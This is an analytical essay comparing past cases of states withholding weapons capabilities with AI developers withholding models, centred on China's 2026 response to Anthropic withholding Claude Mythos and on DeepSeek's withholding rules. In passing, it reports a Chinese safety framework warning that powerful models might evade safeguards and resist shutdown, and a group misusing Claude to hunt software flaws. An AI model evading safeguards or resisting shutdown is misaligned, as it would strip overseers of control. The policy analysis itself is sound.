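| North Korea | 40 | 50 | 0.8 |

A government that put the chance of a bomb at 30% in Iraq and 70% in North Korea would attack Iraq, even though Iraq was less likely to have one. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly thought that the United States should treat even a 1% chance of a catastrophic threat as a certainty. By the same rule, attacking over a 1% chance makes sense only if the losses from the catastrophe would be more than 100 times the losses from attacking.

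The political scientist David Lake thinks this account makes the war look too rational. He argues that American leaders ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes, and that Saddam failed to find out how determined they were. Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam's plan to rely on French or Russian opposition, and then on American casualties, was risky but sensible. They concede that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so damaging. This is a large gap because much of the result depends on L. A government that came to believe that AI would give a decisive strategic advantage could make the same mistake by following the same logic.

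Saddam also had reasons to leave some doubt about his weapons, since he may have wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to think he still had dangerous ones. Such doubt sometimes protects a state. In the early 1990s the CIA thought there was an even chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs, and this may have made some American officials more cautious. Doubt failed to protect Iraq twice. In early 1991 American commanders worried that Iraq might have a crude bomb, but their forces attacked anyway.

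Iraq resembles a developer that has really given up a capability but cannot open its data centres to inspectors. The important difference is the risk to the attacker. It is hardly conceivable that a state would invade the United States or China to shut down an AI company, though sabotage is conceivable. The comparison is closer for a developer in a small state with no nuclear weapons or powerful allies. Even there, a developer that had never built the capability would not have Iraq's history of hiding real weapons programmes.

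### Would mutual restraint survive a crisis?

In all these cases, only one side held back. If American and Chinese developers both locked away their most dangerous capabilities, each could still unlock its own. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, considered a similar arrangement in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). He argued that if every nuclear power dismantled its bombs, they could all still rebuild them, and the useful question about any country would be how many weapons it could make and how soon.

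Inspectors could not solve this problem, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of Schelling's refrigerator. Schelling concluded that this would be "a nervous world", in which a responsible government would make sure it had some plutonium for an emergency and assume that others did too. When war seemed likely, they would all hurry to rearm, and the first to finish could bomb its enemies' facilities or demand their surrender.

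Suppose State A can rebuild its weapons in three weeks and State B in five. If both start together, A will be the only nuclear power for two weeks. B therefore has a reason to start early or to attack A's facilities within the first three weeks, and A has a reason to expect either move. If both could rearm two weeks faster, A's advantage would still last two weeks, but diplomats would have one week to prevent it instead of three.

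The writer Jonathan Schell had defended the opposite view in 1984. He argued that if every country could rebuild its bombs, an aggressor would still face nuclear retaliation, only later, and that nobody could start a nuclear war by accident because no weapons would be ready to fire. Michael Mazarr saw great potential in the idea in 1997. The strategist Colin Gray called it "appallingly poor", and the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought it would only cause instability.

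Nobody can test these claims directly, because no such world has existed since the invention of the bomb. Fuhrmann expects latent deterrence to work against some threats, but not against an invasion that could topple a government within days, before it could build a weapon.

Bollfrass (2009) observes in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling's argument depends on the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons, which would make them irresistible in a major crisis. How well the argument applies to AI depends on the same assumption. If both sides can unlock a hacking model in an hour, neither gains much from an hour's lead unless it can disable the other's forces in that time. But if the AI can design its own successors, a short lead might grow quickly. That would make the race Schelling describes more dangerous, because AI weights are even easier to hide than plutonium and diplomats might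 have only hours to stop the race. The large data centres needed to run the AI would be easier to find, which makes them obvious first targets.

### EternalBlue

The closest precedent for a withheld hacking capability is EternalBlue, a tool the NSA developed to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly kept the flaw secret for about five years to use it for spying. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly because the NSA had learned of a theft and warned the company. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

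On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The same governments attributed that attack to the Russian military.

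WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch came out, and many victims had not installed it. Landolt and colleagues allow roughly that long for all users to install an update. The tool was useful to the two states whether or not they feared the NSA or had any opinion about its intentions, and somebody else had already stolen it.

EternalBlue's owner kept it secret but could still use it, so the case is weak evidence about a developer that renounces a capability altogether. It is much better evidence about a developer that keeps a list of unreported flaws or shares them only with its government. A stolen AI model could do more lasting harm than EternalBlue, which lost most of its value once people had patched one flaw. A model with the skills of Claude Mythos could go on finding others.

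### The cases that history leaves out

In these cases, rivals' responses depended on whether they could verify the restraint and how much they stood to lose by attacking. The table also includes the 1994 crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's nuclear programme. The crisis ended when North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under inspection.

| What the state held back | Could the rival check? | Cost of attacking | What the rival did |
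| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States: biological weapons, from 1969 | Poorly | Extremely high | Armed in secret |
| North Korea: plutonium production, from 1994 | Partly | Very high | Made a deal |
| Iraq: nuclear weapons, by 2003 | Poorly | Low, it thought | Invaded |
| Iran: an assembled bomb, by 2025 | Partly | Acceptable, it thought | Bombed the facilities |
| Japan: an assembled bomb, today | Fairly well | Very high, because of the American alliance | Has not attacked |

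Restraint alone clearly did not protect a state. The two states that were attacked were both old enemies of the attacker, and neither could make an attack too damaging for it. In the peaceful cases, good monitoring and the prospect of serious harm to an attacker tend to occur together, so five examples cannot show which matters more.

These cases are also a biased sample, because restraint that works leaves little evidence. Suppose ten governments consider attacking a state, and its restraint persuades eight of them not to. The other two start wars that historians study for decades, and anyone who looked only at those wars would conclude that restraint always fails. The eight decisions not to attack may leave only a few secret memos, or no record at all if the leaders simply stopped worrying.

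The choice of cases can also make restraint look far more protective than it is. Dozens of countries have never built biological or nuclear weapons and nobody has attacked them for it, but most had no enemy that was considering an attack, so counting them all as successes would be misleading.

Attacks that governments planned and then dropped are more informative, because the danger was real and something averted it. In the cases Fuhrmann describes, governments usually dropped their plans because of the losses they expected, fear of condemnation or the lack of a willing ally. North Korea in 1994 is the clearest case in which the target's own restraint seems to have helped, but the United States also feared what a war would do to South Korea. North Korea's nuclear freeze lasted about eight years, and the country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

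## How did China respond when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos?

China's response to Claude Mythos in 2026 is the best-documented case of a rival country reacting to a withheld AI model. It is easy to establish what Chinese journalists and ministers published, but officials' private views are much less certain because most reports of them rely on unnamed sources.

### Respect and suspicion in April

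Chinese customers could not officially have bought Mythos even if Anthropic had released it. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to overseas companies that China might control. Many Chinese programmers used Claude anyway, according to ChinaTalk, although some people called it "anti-China AI" because of the views of Anthropic's chief executive.

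The first commentary after the announcement on 7 April was mostly respectful. In the articles ChinaTalk translated, few observers openly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model. A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision, arguing that describing the threat would push people to improve their defences, while releasing the capability could cause a catastrophe. The writer added that nobody yet knew whether Anthropic had judged correctly.

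Others suspected a commercial motive. The Founder Park article cited earlier imagined Anthropic promising to protect companies that shared its values, with those that paid most near the front of the queue. "Collecting protection money makes money too," it said. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, thought the caution was real but that Anthropic was also showing off its pricing power, since Glasswing partners would eventually pay much more for Mythos than Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6.

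These few articles from the technology press are weak evidence about the Chinese government. Writers on security were more alarmed but also saw an opportunity. On 17 April 中国电子报 (2026), a newspaper for China's electronics industry, reported that insiders were comparing Mythos to a nuclear weapon. The newspaper expected the model to speed up the Chinese security industry's move to AI and home-grown products. 马, in *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案*, an April article in the Global Times, called the model's skill a double-edged sword and presented a Chinese answer to it.

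In June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos the "cyber nuclear weapon" of the AI era. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) reports that he said China needed its own system for cyber offence and defence, then promoted his company's product. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, but the speech shows that a Chinese company saw a market for a domestic equivalent.

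### The request in Singapore

In April, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held a meeting in Singapore. A representative of a Chinese think tank there urged Anthropic staff to change the company's policy and let China have Mythos. Anthropic refused. The New York Times broke the story on 12 May, and the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 summarises it in *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026).

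The conversation was *track-two diplomacy*, in which people without official authority try out ideas that governments might later discuss formally. The report gives a place and an occasion, so the exchange seems well established, but it is much less clear whether the representative was acting for Beijing.

People familiar with the matter said that the White House's National Security Council paid close attention when it learned of the request, and that some officials thought Beijing was trying several routes to America's most advanced AI. Asking openly is the least hostile of those routes, and a rival has less reason to do it again if a government treats the request as part of a plot.

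### Official anxiety in August

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned in 2026 that AI was making it easier for countries to attack each other's computer systems. It did not single out Mythos. But *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, an August Bloomberg report in The Business Times, cites unnamed people who said Beijing feared that the United States could use models like Mythos as offensive weapons. Officials also asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes.

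Both concerns are natural for a country left out of Project Glasswing. Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave Bloomberg a broader explanation, saying China worried that American AI companies could collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military.

According to Bloomberg's sources, Beijing was drawing up responses in case the United States punished Chinese AI companies, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened to do over alleged theft of intellectual property. The options included sanctions and adding American AI companies to a restricted list, but Beijing was not preparing any immediate action against Anthropic or other American developers. China's Commerce Ministry publicly promised "all necessary measures". China was therefore threatening to retaliate for American sanctions, rather than for Anthropic's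 decision to withhold a model.

Sanctions would have done Anthropic little harm, since it does not operate in China. But Beijing had shown that it could put pressure on other American companies. In June it imposed export controls on two American rare-earth producers after the Pentagon listed Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese companies as supporters of China's military.

Bloomberg's account is plausible, but its sources may have had their own reasons to talk. Chinese officials were about to hold AI talks with the United States and might have wanted Washington to know they were worried.

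### The security minister's article

The strongest evidence of China's official position is an article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, signed on 13 September and published in China Cyberspace, the journal of the country's internet regulator. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking. Some countries and organisations, he wrote, could now find flaws in bulk, automatically link them into a route of attack and carry out complex break-ins. He said this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, but he gave no example of such an attack (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*).

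Chen listed hacking second among six risks. The first was that hostile forces would use fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts to undermine the Communist Party's rule. In the Chinese text of the article, the third is that Chinese people leak data by typing sensitive information into foreign AI products. The fourth, he says, is that "relevant countries" use national security as an excuse for technology controls and closed-source systems that hold others back. Selling Mythos in China might have eased his concern about technology controls, but it would have worsened his concern about data leaks.

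Chen's interest in AI as a weapon also seems to predate Mythos. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) describes a long editorial on military AI that he published on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement. Given its length, he had probably started writing it before he heard of the model.

Chen's answer to these dangers was to develop AI further, under tighter control. In the opening, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he treats AI as a strategic industry and calls for self-reliance, with security as a minimum requirement. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), another Bloomberg report, he saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states.

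Chen's article appeared a day after Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development, but it did not mention the essay, and there is no sign that he timed it as a response. The Global Times did respond, calling Amodei's proposal a "Cold War script", according to *陸官方稱 美加劇AI科技失衡*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

Martin notes that Chen left out China's own offensive hacking, which Beijing routinely denies. Leaked documents reported earlier in 2026 appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. If the documents are genuine, China's security services may doubt that their American counterparts would leave a model like Mythos unused.

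### Catching up, and guarding what China had

Chinese companies narrowed the gap during the year. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, reportedly rivalled some of the best American models. Z.ai later reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. By that measure, a Chinese model had matched Mythos 5 on an important hacking skill within six months of its release. The score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working exploits, a skill on which Claude Opus 5 fell short.

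It is hard to say how much of this progress was a response to Anthropic's restraint. Chinese companies were competing with leading American companies long before Mythos. A Carnegie Endowment commentary noted that by January 2025, both DeepSeek and Moonshot had released models that competed with OpenAI's o1. Withholding Mythos may have given them another reason to hurry, but they would have kept competing without it.

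China also became more protective of its AI companies. By May, according to the Taiwanese summary of the New York Times report, China had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, and told AI start-ups not to accept American investment without permission. These measures resemble American policy. Both governments were beginning to treat AI companies as strategic assets, and neither measure depended on Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos.

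Some of the response looked more like restraint. Officials discussed with Alibaba and other firms how to reduce the risks of the companies' increasingly powerful models. In August Yuyuantantian, a social-media account that is linked to the state broadcaster and often signals official thinking, proposed releasing future models in tiers, with access based on each model's power and risk. Alibaba and Tencent later released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber skills, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

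American restrictions also helped China present itself as the more generous supplier. Beijing promoted its freely downloadable models, offered training to developing countries and helped launch a 29-member cooperation group on AI. After the June export order cut off Anthropic's customers, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese laboratories could advertise their models as more reliable as well as cheaper. A rival that gains customers from a developer's restraint has a reason to want that restraint to continue.

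### The September summit

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, less than two weeks after Chen's article. The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for machines far beyond human ability.

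The channel could help if an accident like the attack on Hugging Face ever hit a Chinese ministry, because Washington would have an agreed way to explain it, though China might not believe the explanation.

Trump and Xi settled nothing about access or the pace of development. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Xi was more cautious and said AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Trump's remarks would have mattered more to a Chinese official worried about a permanent American advantage than any single company's decision to restrict a model.

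### DeepSeek's rules for withholding

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published rules under which it might withhold the weights of its strongest models. This is the clearest case of a Chinese developer adopting a restraint that American companies already practised. The Russian newspaper АиФ quotes from the document in *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* and gives its title as *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*.

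DeepSeek will judge each model separately on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. Inc. Russia describes the three levels:

| Level | How the model compares in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Behind the best open models | Its standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the best open models, but behind the leading closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval from its ethics committee |
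| L3 | Equal to or better than the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek cannot show a safety margin for an L3 model, it may delay publishing the weights, publish another version instead or restrict particular capabilities. It will test models without the filters that protect its online service, because the downloaded models do not include them.

DeepSeek has not yet closed any model under the rules. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek decides whether to offer a model online separately from whether to release its weights. It could therefore keep a model's weights secret but sell access to everyone, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. That would be a much milder restriction than the one on Mythos Preview.

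The levels are also relative, so the rules may allow DeepSeek to publish a dangerous capability later. If the leading closed models score 84% on a hacking test and the best open model scores 75%, a DeepSeek model that scores 84% is at L3. If the closed models reach 95% a year later, the same DeepSeek model drops to L2 without becoming any worse at hacking. The rules could stop DeepSeek from being the first to make a capability available to everyone, but they might only delay criminals' access to it.

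### Did DeepSeek copy the Americans?

Some features of the policy do suggest foreign influence. Actualno quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on "emerging international discussion". DeepSeek also measures danger against the leading closed models, most of which are American. But the policy's four risks resemble those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, so European regulators may have influenced the document as much as Anthropic did.

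The timing does not fit simple imitation of Anthropic's decision. In July 2026, three months after Anthropic withheld Mythos, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was evidently still committed to open source. He told investors that it was an unshakeable principle, even for the most powerful models, and that he saw no advantage in closing them.

China's AI safety guidance and its AI systems both changed between July and December. In September, the day after Chen's article, China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI safety framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk. According to Actualno, it was the first version to warn that the most powerful models might evade their safeguards and resist being shut down. The framework is only guidance, but Chinese companies have good reasons to listen to their regulators. Chinese AI systems had also begun to write code and carry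 out long tasks on their own, which made the risks more concrete.

Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) offers a longer-term domestic explanation. It argues that the Communist Party uses technology for economic growth when it thinks China is behind, and reasserts control when it thinks China is strong. DeepSeek's policy fits this pattern because it came in a year when Chinese models were catching up. But the analysis is mainly about political control, and many countries might tighten rules as their models become more dangerous.

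DeepSeek's concern about these risks predates Mythos. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported, citing an unnamed source, that the company had tested its models for such risks internally. DeepSeek shared little of this work. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for releasing its V3.2 model without publishing any safety tests. This was normal in China. The research company SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

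Domestic pressure and DeepSeek's own progress therefore seem to explain the policy better than imitation of Anthropic. A company whose models are far behind the leaders has little worth withholding, and DeepSeek wrote its strictest rules for models that match the leaders. American practice probably influenced the form of the rules, and may have made them easier to defend to customers used to downloading every model.

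### Is there any record of an attack?

There is no public record of the Chinese government attacking Anthropic because it withheld Mythos. Nobody has publicly accused China of stealing the weights, sabotaging the company's data centres or using force against them.

Distillation is the closest thing to a Chinese response, but American agencies did not say the Chinese government had ordered it. The White House also suspected, without proof, that there had been Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion in their conversations with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

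In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for software flaws and had found several in a major security product. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group misused Claude to target someone else's software rather than attacking Anthropic, and Anthropic did not report any link between the group and the Chinese state.

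A missile strike or a wrecked data centre would have been hard to hide, so it is fairly safe to conclude that neither happened. Espionage is much harder to rule out.

### What caused the reaction?

Anthropic did three other things that could explain much of China's reaction. It advertised the capability while withholding it, campaigned for controls on the chips China could buy, and openly treated the Chinese government as an enemy. In August Amodei called the Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments.

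His hostility cannot be the whole explanation, since Chen also named an OpenAI model. The US government's chip controls and threats of sanctions probably mattered more, because Chen listed technology controls alongside closed-source systems, and the Commerce Ministry's threat was explicitly about sanctions. The complaint about access has more to do with Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers than with Project Glasswing, since the company could have released Mythos to everyone else and still received the request it refused in Singapore.

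Nobody can rerun 2026 with a different decision, but the evidence gives some idea of how China might have reacted. The last two columns of this table are inferences:

| | Announced but withheld, as happened | Released openly, except in China | Kept secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of American hacking | High, because officials knew what the model could do | High, with criminals to fear as well | Low until someone found out |
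| Resentment at being left out | High | Still considerable, though some people would use resellers | None until someone found out |
| Chinese copying | From weaker models only | Distillation of Mythos itself | From weaker models only |
| Chinese competition | Strong | Strong, with help from distillation | Strong, but without Mythos as a target |

Open release would probably have caused less suspicion about what Anthropic was hiding, because Chinese researchers could have tested the model through resellers. But criminals could have used it too, and China says it is one of the countries that suffer most from cyberattacks. China would still have had reason to worry that the American government had an unrestricted version.

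Secrecy might have delayed the alarm in China, but news of the model had leaked before Anthropic announced it. An error in the company's systems exposed a draft blog post that called the model its most powerful yet and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. If Anthropic had then refused to discuss the model, Chinese officials would have known that a dangerous capability existed and that its developer wanted to hide it. Complete secrecy would also have been difficult while dozens of partner organisations were using the model to give defenders a head start.
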